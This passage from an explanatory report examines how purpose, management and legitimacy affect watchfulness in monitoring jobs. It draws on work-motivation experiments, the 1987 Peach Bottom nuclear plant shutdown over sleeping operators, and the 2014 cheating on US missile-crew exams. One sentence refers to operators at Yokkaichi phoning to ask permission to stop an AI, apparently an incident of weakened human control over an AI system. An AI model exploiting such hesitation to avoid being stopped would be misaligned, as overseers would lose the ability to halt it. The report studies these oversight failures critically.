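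The radiology result is the closest this research comes to evidence that purpose helps people detect something, but it is hard to interpret. If accuracy means the share of correct diagnoses, it could rise by 46 per cent only from a starting point below about 68 per cent. That would be low for trained radiologists, so the study probably measured something narrower than ordinary diagnosis. A photograph also makes each scan look different from the last, which could hold a radiologist's attention without adding to their sense of purpose. And radiologists expect to make a judgement about each scan, whereas an operator may spend months looking at readings that need none.

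### Work that nobody keeps

Grant added purpose to existing jobs, whereas Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, tried to remove as much purpose as they could from two simple tasks.

In the first experiment, 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter s. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet and five cents less for each one after that, and could stop whenever they liked. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. For others, the experimenter put each sheet on a tall pile without looking at it, and for the rest, the experimenter fed each sheet straight into a shredder.

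Students completed 9.03 sheets on average when the experimenter acknowledged their work, 6.77 when the experimenter put it on a pile without acknowledging it, and 6.34 when they watched it being shredded. The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be chance, so ignoring people's work discouraged them about as much as destroying it. In a control room, the equivalent of the pile would be a shift log that everyone knows nobody reads.

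The students could easily have cheated by handing in sheets they had not properly searched. Those whose sheets were shredded could not have been caught, so they had reason to carry on for longer if they cared only about money, but they stopped soonest. When the researchers checked the sheets from the pile, they found no cheating. Students who felt ignored did less work but still did it honestly, at least for the few minutes the task lasted.

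The second experiment used Bionicles, Lego figures with 40 pieces each. Forty Harvard students earned $2.00 for the first figure they built, $1.89 for the second, and less for each one after that. For half the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2.

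Fast builders went on for much longer than slow ones among students who kept their figures, as expected when faster work pays better, but speed made little difference among students who saw their figures dismantled. In the second group, the most capable people no longer did the most work, which would worry an institution that relies on its best operators to do more than the minimum.

Both experiments measured when people chose to stop, but an operator who has lost interest has to stay until the relief crew arrives. If the results apply to operators at all, they probably apply to the checks operators make on their own initiative, such as calling up an extra display or walking over to look at a pump that sounds odd. Nobody would notice straight away if a crew made fewer of these checks.

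### More images, or more accurate ones

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, measured the quantity and accuracy of work separately. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They clicked on the centre of every cell in medical images, each of which contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. They earned ten cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to two cents.

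One group heard that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, who had more images than they could label. A second group heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group got the same instructions as the second, along with a warning that nobody would keep their work.

| Averages for each group | Medical purpose | No purpose given | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
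| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| How meaningful workers found the task (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Workers who knew they were labelling tumour cells clearly did more work. They were 23 per cent more likely than workers given no purpose to label five or more images, and they worked for slightly less money per hour. Warning workers that their work would be thrown away had no reliable effect on how many images they labelled.

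People who were told their work had a medical purpose worked for longer but not more carefully. In Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis, the purpose raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who were warned that their work would be discarded kept working but took less care, and the warning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points.

The first half of that finding is less certain than it appears. The main analysis counts every image equally, so people who labelled dozens of images affect the result most, and accuracy was much lower after the tenth image. The table instead averages the accuracy of each worker, and by that measure accuracy was 2.5 points higher when the task was given a medical purpose. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in only about one in forty experiments.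 Purpose may therefore have made the typical worker a little more careful, though this effect is small compared with the increase in quantity.

The second half has a different problem: workers who learned that their labels would be discarded also learned that nobody would check them. Chandler and Kapelner point out that this alone removes the incentive to click carefully. The workers' ratings support that explanation, because the group whose work was discarded found the task hardly less meaningful than the group given no purpose. An experimenter could separate the lack of checking from the loss of purpose by checking every label, paying for accuracy and then visibly deleting the results. Until someone does, the drop in accuracy supports checking people's work at least as strongly as it supports giving that work a purpose.

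Even a clear result would have to be applied to a control room with caution. Every image contained 90 cells, so workers always had something to find, and the hard part was clicking precisely. Chandler and Kapelner expect their findings to hold for other short-term work but say the findings do not easily extend to long-term employment.

### Following rules when nobody is watching

An operator may believe in the work but think the people in charge have no right to give orders. Tom Tyler and Steven Blader of New York University studied how internal legitimacy, the belief that those in charge do have that right, affects whether employees follow rules.

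In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, Tyler (2005) distinguishes two ways employers can get employees to follow rules. Under command and control, the employer watches staff and rewards or punishes them. Under self-regulation, employees follow rules because they consider the rule-makers legitimate and the rules consistent with their own values. Surveillance is expensive because people hide wrongdoing, and it can make employees feel distrusted.

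Tyler also separates ordinary compliance from *deference*, which means following a rule even when no one would know if you broke it. Deference matters more in a control room at night, when a crew could skip a check and record it as done.

Blader and Tyler compared these approaches in two surveys, which they describe in an article for NYU's Stern School of Business. The first survey went to employees in one division of a multinational bank, and 540 replied. They had worked at the bank for 13 years on average, so they resemble career operators more than the students and online workers in the other research do. They rated how often they followed policies, how often they did so when nobody would know, and how often they broke rules. They also answered questions about how closely their supervisor watched them, how much a punishment would hurt, and whether they accepted their superiors' authority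 and shared the company's values.

Legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than the threat of punishment did. The second survey, which covered employees in many American industries, had mostly similar results, though legitimacy mattered somewhat more than shared values. Unlike in the first survey, employees who expected to be caught if they broke the rules also followed them more. Surveillance and sanctions influenced plain compliance more than legitimacy and values did, but had less influence on deference and on avoiding deliberate rule-breaking. This may be because fear of punishment works mainly when people are being watched.

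Blader and Tyler did not change anyone's view of their employer, so their evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. The causation could run in reverse, with people who habitually follow rules coming to approve of the rule-makers. The questions also overlap. In one of the questions measuring legitimacy, Blader and Tyler asked whether "disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", and someone who agrees will naturally report following the supervisor's policies. As in any survey, people may also describe themselves as more obedient than they are.

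To address that last problem, Blader and Tyler asked the supervisors of many people in the second survey to rate how well those employees followed rules. These ratings are a useful check on ordinary compliance but a poor one on deference, because supervisors cannot observe how employees behave when unsupervised. Deference therefore has the weakest independent evidence, even though it matters most for an unobserved night crew.

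Good oversight also requires more than following rules. An employee who thinks that disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified will probably complete the nightly checks, but may hesitate to shut down a plant when the supervisor wants to keep it running. An institution that wants both needs staff who accept its rules and believe that those rules really allow them to object.

According to Tyler, legitimacy comes mainly from fair procedures, so employees accept an organisation's authority when they think it makes decisions fairly. If he is right, leaving an operator's fault report unanswered could do more damage than the fault itself. Fairness may also affect how crews respond to planted tests, which are a form of surveillance. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students did the most work when the experimenter examined their sheets. They seem to have taken this as interest in their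 work, and operators might see planted tests the same way if managers used the results to improve training rather than to assign blame.

### From short tasks to months on watch

None of these studies measured whether a sense of purpose helps people detect rare faults over a period of months. The radiologists had to detect something, but without long stretches in which nothing happened. The lifeguards had to wait for rare emergencies, but no one tested whether they noticed them. The bank employees had years of service, but they gave their opinions at only one point in time.

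The most dependable finding is that purpose makes people do more voluntary work, as it did among callers, students and online workers. It would probably have a similar effect on operators who choose how thoroughly to look around. Purpose is much less likely to prevent the vigilance decrement, since wartime radar crews suffered from it while hunting submarines. Results from nurses and radiologists suggest that purpose brings a real improvement in accuracy, but those from image labellers suggest a small one at most.

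Losing a purpose also differs from never having had one. The online workers whose labels were discarded had no history with the task and could leave after five minutes. When an operator stops believing in a plant after fifteen years, training, habits and colleagues may keep the work careful for some time, or the disappointment may be worse because it came so late. An afternoon's experiment can't show which is more likely.

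A direct test would be feasible. Suppose operators in an ordinary group catch 70 per cent of planted tests, and regular contact with the people who depend on the plant would raise this to 80 per cent. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 290 tests in each group. Thirty operators per group, each tested once a week, would complete that many in about ten weeks, but the study would need to run somewhat longer because one person's results tend to resemble each other. Running it for a year would also show whether the benefit wore off. Airports could do the study sooner because they already run planted tests.

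## Peach Bottom, 1987: a nuclear plant shut because its operators slept

Control room operators at the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania neglected their work for at least five months, far longer than any of those experiments lasted. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors there, licensed in 1973 and 1974. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the company to shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC had lost confidence in the operators and the managers who were supposed to supervise them, although there had been no accident. The company needed two years to regain that confidence.

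### From one sleeping operator to a shutdown order

The first sign came on 10 June 1985, when an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) saw a reactor operator who appeared to be asleep. Officials met about it eleven days later, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). In June 1986 NRC staff published a regular assessment of the plant, in which they saw no evidence that managers were improving operations and found a complacent attitude towards following procedures. Three days later the agency proposed a fine for a series of errors by licensed operators. It had already fined the company three times over staff errors, and its most senior official now wrote to the company's chairman about the pattern.

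On 24 March 1987 the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling. According to the NRC's first findings, in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), one or more of the control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise failed to pay attention for at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The NRC also found that managers at every level of the plant had either condoned this or should have known about it.

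Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the NRC's commissioners that operators had also played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. The company's own investigators had heard more serious allegations. Their interview notes came to light through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the notes in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). One or more witnesses said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Others described fights with rubber bands and paper balls. The allegations extended to clerks, technical advisers and the operators who walked the plant,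 some of whom had reportedly locked themselves in a hut with covered windows to sleep. These statements were untested, but they came from several groups of people.

### Why the warnings failed

INPO warned the company's two most senior executives in January 1985 that performance at the plant was slipping, and a year later gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade. The company started one improvement programme in 1985 and a larger one in 1986, and INPO raised the plant's grade by one step that autumn. The sleeping that the NRC later confirmed had begun by about then.

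INPO's notes from January 1985 suggest why the programmes achieved so little. Managers and supervisors were widely unwilling to confront or correct their staff. Plant managers also believed their superiors might overrule them if they enforced high standards. A supervisor who found an operator asleep therefore had little reason to expect support for disciplining him. Some supervisors also slept on duty.

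The fines did not change this. The company paid them for particular errors that had already happened. NRC staff had complained in 1986 that managers concentrated on complying with rules rather than on why people kept breaking them, and a fine for each broken rule may well have encouraged that habit.

Quality assurance, the department that checks whether a plant follows its own procedures, should have been an independent safeguard. The NRC listed the department's failure to notice the sleeping among the nine issues behind the shutdown. One witness told the company's investigators that when a quality inspector came to watch a shift handover, the crew threw him out of the control room and laughed about it afterwards. He had come to watch the right people at the right time, but the crew evidently felt no obligation to respect his authority.

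Six engineers from General Electric, which designed the reactors, finally exposed the problem. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 and put them on shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and one crew kept an engineer away from the controls. The engineers reported what they saw to the utility's managers and, when nothing improved, to the NRC. Pate thought that bringing in outsiders had probably made the operators behave worse, and he disliked measures that bypassed the normal chain of command. He may have been right about the resentment, but managers in that chain had already failed to fix the problem, and the engineers succeeded partly because they were outside it.

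### The inspector who nearly fell asleep

After the engineers' report, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors watched the control room almost continuously, and one of them was soon accused of sleeping on duty too. The NRC's *Investigation of Alleged NRC Inspector Misconduct* covers the night of 29 to 30 March 1987, two days before the shutdown order. The operator at the Unit 3 panel said that at about 2 a.m. an inspector sitting beside him closed his eyes and let his chin sink to his chest. When the operator started talking to him, the inspector stood up, stretched and left. The operator said this happened again an hour or two later. A shift supervisor remembered both of that night's inspectors struggling to stay awake.

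The inspector agreed that he had been slouching with drooping eyes at around five o'clock, but he insisted he had never slept. He said he went to another office at about half past five to revive himself. Door records show he was out of the control room from 5.27 to 6.16.

The NRC's internal investigators concluded that the evidence did not substantiate the allegation that the inspector had been asleep. Even the operator at the panel could not say whether he had been. The investigators accepted that he had been in danger of falling asleep, and found that he had followed his instructions by leaving. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the NRC was judging its own employee and the witnesses worked in a control room whose operators were under investigation for sleeping.

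Both sides agreed on the more important point, that the inspector could barely keep his eyes open by five in the morning, much like the operators who filled in Jensen's forms at that hour. He was there to find out whether operators were sleeping, and he knew how bad it would look if he did the same. Knowing why he was there did not keep him alert, though it probably helped to get him out of the chair. The NRC had also put two inspectors on each evening and night shift, partly so that one could rest, while Peach Bottom's operators had much less cover.

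### Four causes and a rejected plan

In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan that blamed four things:

- Plant managers had led badly.
- The company had not started training replacement operators in time.
- The station's culture came from coal- and oil-fired plants and from the years before Three Mile Island, and had not adapted to stricter nuclear standards.
- Corporate managers had been slow to see how serious the problems were becoming.

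The company's leaders defended this account in public the following month. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987), J. L. Everett, the company's chairman, described low morale and an attitude among some operators that bordered on arrogance. Austin attributed the trouble to the age and history of this one site. Everett said the company's other nuclear plant, Limerick, had earned very high marks, and called it the opposite of Peach Bottom.

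The NRC suspended its review of the plan on 8 October. Its main objection was that the company had failed to find and correct its own problems, and the plan did not explain why that would change. The plan also did not link each cause to the actions meant to address it, so nobody could tell whether completing those actions would solve the problems.

Pate's criticism was harsher. Operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other measures, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held to account. He warned that operators there and elsewhere would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of them. According to Pate, Austin told him in September that the company's consultants had traced the problems to the plant alone. The next day the head of the consulting firm said that the problems were rooted in the corporate organisation, and that he had told the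 company's leaders so some weeks before. Pate saw this as another case of executives being unable or unwilling to face the problem, though he did not accuse either man of lying. In his covering letter to the NRC, Austin accepted that senior management was responsible for the company's inadequate response, but added that Pate's letter raised no new issues of substance.

The company rewrote the plan in two parts. The company now admitted that its corporate managers had failed to recognise the growing problems and so had not done enough about them, and it matched each of the nine shutdown issues to a cause, an objective and a set of actions. The chairman and Austin both retired in March 1988. Under new leaders, the company revised the plan again in April, and the NRC's staff accepted it in October.

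### What the company changed

Before the shutdown, one senior executive had been responsible for all the company's power stations, and the same engineering and maintenance departments served nuclear and conventional plants. The new structure had an executive vice president with only nuclear duties, and a vice president based at Peach Bottom with authority over almost everyone who worked there. The company reorganized because it had been hard to tell who was responsible for a problem at the plant.

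Most of the leaders were also new to the site. Of the top 16 line managers, 7 came from outside the company and only 3 from Peach Bottom. The site vice president was a retired rear admiral. To end the operators' isolation from management, the company gave each of the six shifts a manager with an engineering degree who represented the plant manager through the night. Management posts on site rose from 23 to 54.

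At first, quality inspectors watched every shift full time. Once the new crews had completed training and shown they could do the job, the company switched to random checks that would cover every crew. It also merged its quality departments and had them report to the executive vice president, which the NRC considered high enough to keep them free of undue pressure over cost and schedule. Pate thought the plan had too many monitors and committees, which would tell staff that top management had no faith in its own managers. His concern was reasonable, but Peach Bottom's managers had recently given people reason to doubt them.

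The company's remedies for the operators began with a staff shortage. The plant had enough licensed people to meet its legal minimum, but no reserve. Operators worked long overtime, complained about its effect on their families, and saw no way of ever getting off shift work. The company raised the entry requirements and starting pay, and ran faster training courses. It borrowed three licensed staff from another plant to process the permits that maintenance workers needed, a job that had taken up much of the control room staff's attention. By October 1988 Peach Bottom had 25 reactor operators. Eleven of them held licences only for a reactor that was shut down or refuelling, so the plant had enough operators to run one unit but not two.

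With more operators, the company could spare some from shift work. It planned to let them spend two or three months at a time processing permits, or move into training, quality assurance or planning. It also looked into paying for engineering degrees and giving operators leave to study. Without this help, the new job of shift manager would have been one more that most operators could not get.

Two changes dealt with tiredness directly. Crews had been rotating backwards through the day, evening and night shifts. A task force that included operators switched them to forward rotation, which research had generally found less tiring, and operators told the NRC the change made them feel better. The company also aimed for a 40-hour week whenever the plant was running, partly by spreading routine maintenance across all three shifts and throughout the year.

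The retraining shows most clearly what the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought was wrong. Licensed operators took a six-week course on self-awareness, communication and handling conflict, then spent eight days in a simulator with their new crews. The course did not cover how a reactor works, because the NRC rated the operators' technical knowledge and experience as high and gave this as a reason for keeping some of them. All the crews passed an NRC assessment in January 1988. In August and September, examiners found weaknesses in how crews used some procedures and carried out the emergency plan. The reactors had been idle for well over a year by then, so lack of practice may have played a part.

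A new grievance procedure also required managers to answer complaints, giving a supervisor 20 days to respond before the employee could take the matter higher. If Tyler is right that people accept authority when they think it treats them fairly, this rule may have improved discipline as much as the revised disciplinary code did.

### Fines, restart and the guards of 2007

In August 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine ever. It also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 each for 33 present and former operators, which the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* describes as the first for individual operators. The agency considered revoking the operators' licences but decided against it because they had been candid and had mostly accepted personal responsibility when they could have blamed their managers. The retraining also appeared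 to have worked, and management bore much of the blame for the climate in which the sleeping became routine.

The fines were small compared with the cost of the shutdown, which the company put at $58 million for 1987 alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the total had reached about $250 million by 17 April 1989, when the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart. Of the plant's 39 control room operators, 24 had been there at the time of the shutdown. The company had replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones.

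Not everyone was sure that the improvement would last. At a public meeting in Maryland in 1988, a resident asked what assurance there was that management would not deteriorate again. The NRC's written reply described the recovery plan, which could not guarantee that. According to a memorandum filed with Stello's paper, a commissioner who visited in March 1989 learned that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months. NRC inspectors told him that attitudes would take time to change. They also worried that the company was so focused on its operators that it might neglect other parts of the plant.

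Both reactors returned to service and were still producing electricity decades later. The inspectors' worry turned out to be reasonable, however, because security guards at the plant later fell asleep on duty. There had been signs of this in 1988, when residents complained that guards were exhausted and that some slept at their posts. The NRC partly substantiated the complaints and found that guards had typically worked 60 to 70 hours a week. The company hired more guards and cut the overtime, but inspectors still found staffing problems that July.

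In 2007 a guard named Kerry Beal filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they waited between patrols, and a New York television station broadcast the video. The guards worked for a contractor, Wackenhut. Philadelphia Electric had merged into Exelon, which now operated the plant. Months earlier, the NRC had received a written warning and passed it to Exelon, which found no evidence of sleeping. The episode does not show that the control room had relapsed, since it involved different people in a different job twenty years later. But a warning through official channels had again failed, and someone had to go outside them.

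### Tired, badly led, stuck or indifferent

Fatigue contributed. The sleeping was worst at night, among people working long overtime on a tiring shift rotation, and even the NRC's inspector struggled to stay awake. But tired people do not usually start paper fights or throw out a quality inspector. Nor can fatigue explain why colleagues and supervisors let the sleeping continue for months, when they could have woken people up or sent them for a walk.

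The record most strongly supports bad management as the explanation. The NRC called the failures of corporate management the primary cause, and INPO had been describing them since 1985. The restart offers some further evidence, because most of the operators who returned to work in 1989 had been there before, but their managers were new. However, the operators had also been retrained, fined and given more colleagues, and they knew that inspectors were watching, so the effect of the new managers is hard to isolate. Regulators are also inclined to find management failures, which they can order a company to correct. Lax management explains how operators got away with sleeping, but it is less helpful in explaining why they wanted to.

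Blocked careers help to fill that gap. An operator who expects to work nights until he retires has a reason to resent the company, and the company's analysis mentions the complaints and the hostility. Nobody compared Peach Bottom with plants where operators had better prospects, so the size of the effect is unknown. The shortage of operators connects all three explanations. Managers had failed to train replacements, so the existing staff worked more overtime and could not move to other jobs, which left them tired and resentful.

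Loss of purpose is harder to establish, because investigators do not appear to have asked the operators whether they thought the work mattered. Officials wrote about morale, complacency and attitude. The shutdown order said that sleeping on duty showed "a total disregard for performing licensed duties", but this judgement of the operators' conduct does not establish what they believed. The arrogance that Everett described fits people who thought they were too good to need the rules at least as well as it fits people who thought the job was pointless.

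The evidence does allow a narrower version, in which operators knew that a reactor accident would be terrible but had stopped believing that their own watching made any difference. On most nights they slept and nothing happened, so they got almost none of the feedback that motivation depends on in Hackman and Oldham's multiplicative job model. From the outside, that state of mind would look the same as the complacency the NRC found in 1986. After the retraining, NRC staff confirmed in interviews that operators understood how inattention could affect safety, but nobody seems to have recorded what the operators had believed before it.

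There is much better evidence that the company had lost internal legitimacy. Witnesses said that operators were hostile to management and treated written procedures as guidelines. The company admitted that its managers had failed to make staff willing to meet nuclear standards. The operators could have rejected the people in charge while still believing in nuclear power. Peach Bottom wasn't facing closure, so they had no obvious reason to think the plant had lost its purpose.

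## American missile crews after the Cold War

The officers who stand ready to launch America's land-based nuclear missiles had more reason than Peach Bottom's operators to wonder whether their work still had a point. The Soviet Union, which the missiles existed mainly to deter, collapsed in December 1991. The United States then cut its nuclear arsenal, and the Air Force spent two decades fighting wars in which the missile crews played no part. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at one missile base had been cheating on their monthly exams. The main official review concluded that the crews still cared and that their leaders had let them down. This conflicts with another explanation, that the crews had lost their sense of purpose.

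### Ten missiles and a long drive

The missiles stand in silos around three bases: Malmstrom in Montana, Minot in North Dakota and F. E. Warren in Wyoming. Two officers, a commander and a deputy, look after ten missiles from an underground control centre and would launch them on the president's order. The missiles are always ready to fire, so a crew is always on duty. Crews call each long shift an alert, and they typically did eight a month.

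Lowther, who had served on the Air Force team that investigated the cheating, describes the missile crews' working conditions in *A year later* (2015). Officers drove for up to three hours to reach their control centres, often in vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them. The centres had parts from the 1960s and long lists of overdue repairs, and many smelled musty.

Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, and John Harvey, a retired admiral, led the Independent Review of the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014). They point out that bomber and submarine crews have plenty of other activities, whereas missile crews spend most of their effort on maintenance and security problems at their ten missiles. The crews are there to make sure that nobody ever has to launch, so little happens in a successful year.

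It is hard to judge an officer by an uneventful alert, and exam scores came to matter a great deal. Officers who excelled could become instructors, who did only two alerts a month. Welch and Harvey found that crews worked hard at their duties largely to do fewer of them. B-52 pilots, by contrast, want to fly because they need at least 1,200 flying hours to become instructors. Operators at Peach Bottom resented being stuck on shift work, whereas the best missile officers could reduce their alert duty by becoming instructors, which left the control centres to less experienced people.

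### A mistaken flight and shared exam answers

In 2007 staff at Minot unknowingly loaded several nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, which carried them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. In March 2008 officials discovered that the military had mistakenly shipped nuclear weapon components to Taiwan. The flight ended the careers of several commanders, and the Taiwan shipment eventually led to the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff.

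Officers on alert made neither mistake, but both mistakes changed how they worked. The Air Force put its bombers and missiles under a new command in 2009 and inspected them much more strictly. According to Lowther, the Air Force did not give the new command enough money or staff.

Investigators looking into synthetic drug use happened to find exam material on airmen's phones, and on 15 January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers. Eighty-eight officers came under investigation for cheating, knowing about it or other misconduct. A separate office handled ten more cases that involved classified material.

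The main investigation upheld allegations against 79 officers. Sixteen had lost pay and received a reprimand by February 2015, and most of the others had received milder administrative penalties. Four cases were still open.

### RAND's discussion groups

The commander of the missile force had already asked for help in November 2012 with signs of stress and dissatisfaction among his staff. RAND, a research organisation, had 90 days to investigate. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014) describes 30 discussion groups held across the three bases. The 127 participants included guards, maintenance staff, cooks and 15 spouses, but only 13 launch officers. Each group talked for about 90 minutes and filled in two short questionnaires.

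The researchers measured burnout and stress on scales from 1 to 7, and treated an average burnout score of 4 or more as a sign of burnout. They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they enjoyed their job and that they were often really bored at work.

| Average answers | Burnout (1 to 7) | Stress (1 to 7) | Enjoys the job (1 to 5) | Often bored (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
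| Launch officers | 4.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Junior guards | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Lieutenants in charge of guards | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Maintenance team chiefs | 2.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Launch officers reported more stress than any other group and were also bored. Lieutenants and maintenance chiefs worked on the same missiles at the same remote bases, yet they enjoyed their jobs far more. A maintenance chief can see that a broken part now works, and a lieutenant has people to lead. Both jobs probably offer more of the feedback and discretion that Hackman and Oldham thought people need.

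These averages come from very small groups of volunteers, some of whom had only a day's notice. The researchers did not ask people outside the missile force the same questions, so the averages do not show whether launch officers were more burnt out than other young officers in demanding posts.

The complaints are more informative than the scores. In their written comments, 12 of the 13 launch officers criticised their leaders or the organisation's culture, and 11 said there were too few people for the work. Across the groups, participants described micromanagement, a culture of fear and perfectionism, and superiors who did not listen. They also complained of poor equipment, remote bases and not knowing when they would be allowed to move on. Many thought two years in the job would be bearable if the Air Force kept its promise to let them leave afterwards.

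Still, Hardison and colleagues had the impression that the overwhelming majority cared about the mission. They gave their findings to senior Air Force leaders soon after February 2013, almost a year before the cheating became public.

### What Welch and Harvey blamed

Welch and Harvey's review covered the Navy as well as the Air Force. They concluded that the forces were still doing their job but placing an unsustainable burden on their people, and they blamed much of this on four leadership habits.

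The first was a lack of what they called *mission ownership*. No senior leader with enough power to fix the missile force's problems took responsibility for them. The Air Force had spread responsibility across at least twelve offices and commands. Crews heard former and occasionally serving officials question whether the country still needed their missiles, and noticed that their own leaders did not answer in public.

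Leaders also created a *say-do gap* by telling crews that nothing mattered more than the nuclear mission, then leaving equipment in the control centres broken for months or years. Some repair requests were more than five years old. Because crews still found ways to keep the missiles on alert, senior leaders came to believe that conditions were acceptable.

Welch and Harvey used *micro-perfection* to mean the demand for zero mistakes in everything, including paperwork with no bearing on safety. They accepted that nuclear weapons call for very high standards. But leaders who punish a trivial error as severely as a dangerous one give their staff no reason to concentrate on the dangerous ones. After each mishap, headquarters added steps to prevent a repeat, until no commander could comply with all the instructions at once.

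Passing inspections had become the mission. Units described their daily work to the review team in terms of what inspectors would check. One experienced sergeant complained of spending "more time proving we are doing our job right than actually doing our job".

### Why capable officers might cheat

According to Lowther, the officers who cheated at Malmstrom shared answers to make sure of scoring 100 per cent, not just to pass. They believed that a lower score would hold back their careers or get them punished.

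Some simple arithmetic shows how unreasonable that standard was. Suppose an exam has 30 questions and a well-prepared officer has a 97 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of a perfect score is

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

So this officer, who knows almost everything, will miss a perfect score in most months, and the chance of getting twelve in a row is about one in 58,000. If a commander expects such a record, nearly everyone who achieves it has had an easier exam, inside knowledge or help.

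Cheating also puts pressure on honest colleagues. Once several officers share answers, an honest score of 97 starts to look weak. An officer who reports the others risks ending their careers and losing their friendship, and may gain nothing.

The scores then stop being useful to anyone. Suppose a second officer knows only 85 per cent of the material and would normally miss four or five questions. If both officers have the answers in advance, they both score 100, and their commander can't tell which of them needs more training. Likewise, if a third of the crews across the wing misunderstand a procedure, instructors can see this from honest results and teach it again, but if the crews share answers, everyone appears to understand it.

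The exams may have made this worse. Sailors told Welch and Harvey that when too many people did well, the Navy made its tests harder so that outsiders would not call them lax. The harder tests included obscure questions and led people to memorise checklists that nobody should follow from memory. The reviewers found similar problems in the Air Force. Under such a system, cheating raises the average score, the next exam becomes more obscure, and honest officers have more reason to look for help.

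The crews may still have been able to do their jobs. If Lowther is right that they would all have passed, most of them probably knew what they needed to know, but their commanders could no longer use the scores to check.

Staffing reports hid problems in a similar way. Welch and Harvey often saw charts that showed units 100 per cent staffed. One fairly typical unit among these had only 40 per cent of the qualified technicians and supervisors it was supposed to have, and 140 per cent of the apprentices. The total was right, but the unit had too few experienced people to both do the work and train the apprentices.

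### How inspection can get in the way

Inspections are meant to find weaknesses before they cause accidents, but Welch and Harvey argued that excessive inspection was creating new weaknesses in the nuclear forces.

The most obvious burden of inspections was the time they took. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and similar exercises, including its own rehearsals. It also received 59 official visits. A team inspecting a wing could have 90 people, and at some small units in Europe the inspectors checking a particular job sometimes outnumbered the people who did it.

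Inspection also changed how commanders made decisions. One person's mistake could make a whole wing fail an inspection, even if it had endangered nothing, so commanders protected themselves by adding checks and asking for permission. One squadron commander told the reviewers that his unit could do only what it was told it could do, and had to ask about everything else. Operators at Yokkaichi showed the same failure of authority when they phoned to ask whether they might stop the AI, but in the missile force the organisation had trained its people to hesitate.

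The Personnel Reliability Program is the review's most persuasive example. It is meant to ensure that everyone who works near nuclear weapons is fit to do so, but by 2014 it had turned into a hunt through medical records. Units suspended people from duty for a broken finger, a sprained ankle or an eye test, and some conscientious staff avoided seeing a doctor so as not to leave their colleagues short-handed. The program had therefore given some unfit people a reason to hide their condition. Other staff discovered that they could escape an unpleasant duty by saying they were stressed, even if they were healthy.

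If this is right, adding inspections can lead to more mistakes. A short-staffed unit makes a mistake, so inspectors come more often. Preparing for them takes time away from training, which makes another mistake, and more inspections, more likely. Many of the current and former officers Lowther heard from said that tighter inspection, without extra staff or money, had helped to cause the cheating.

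This argument warrants caution. The stricter inspection regime began because people had flown nuclear warheads across the country without noticing, and even Welch and Harvey called the response necessary and credited it with real improvements. Their evidence against inspection comes mostly from interviews, and people who are inspected rarely ask for more inspection. Nobody compared the performance of heavily and lightly inspected wings.

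Peach Bottom, by contrast, had suffered from too little challenge. During its recovery, inspectors watched people at work on their shifts, whereas many of the nuclear forces' inspectors searched old records for missing entries. Most of the damage that Welch and Harvey describe seems to come from these record searches and the severe penalties attached to them. They wanted fewer agencies inspecting the same unit at once, and inspectors who would report on how well headquarters supported the unit as well as on the unit itself.

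### Had the crews lost their sense of purpose?

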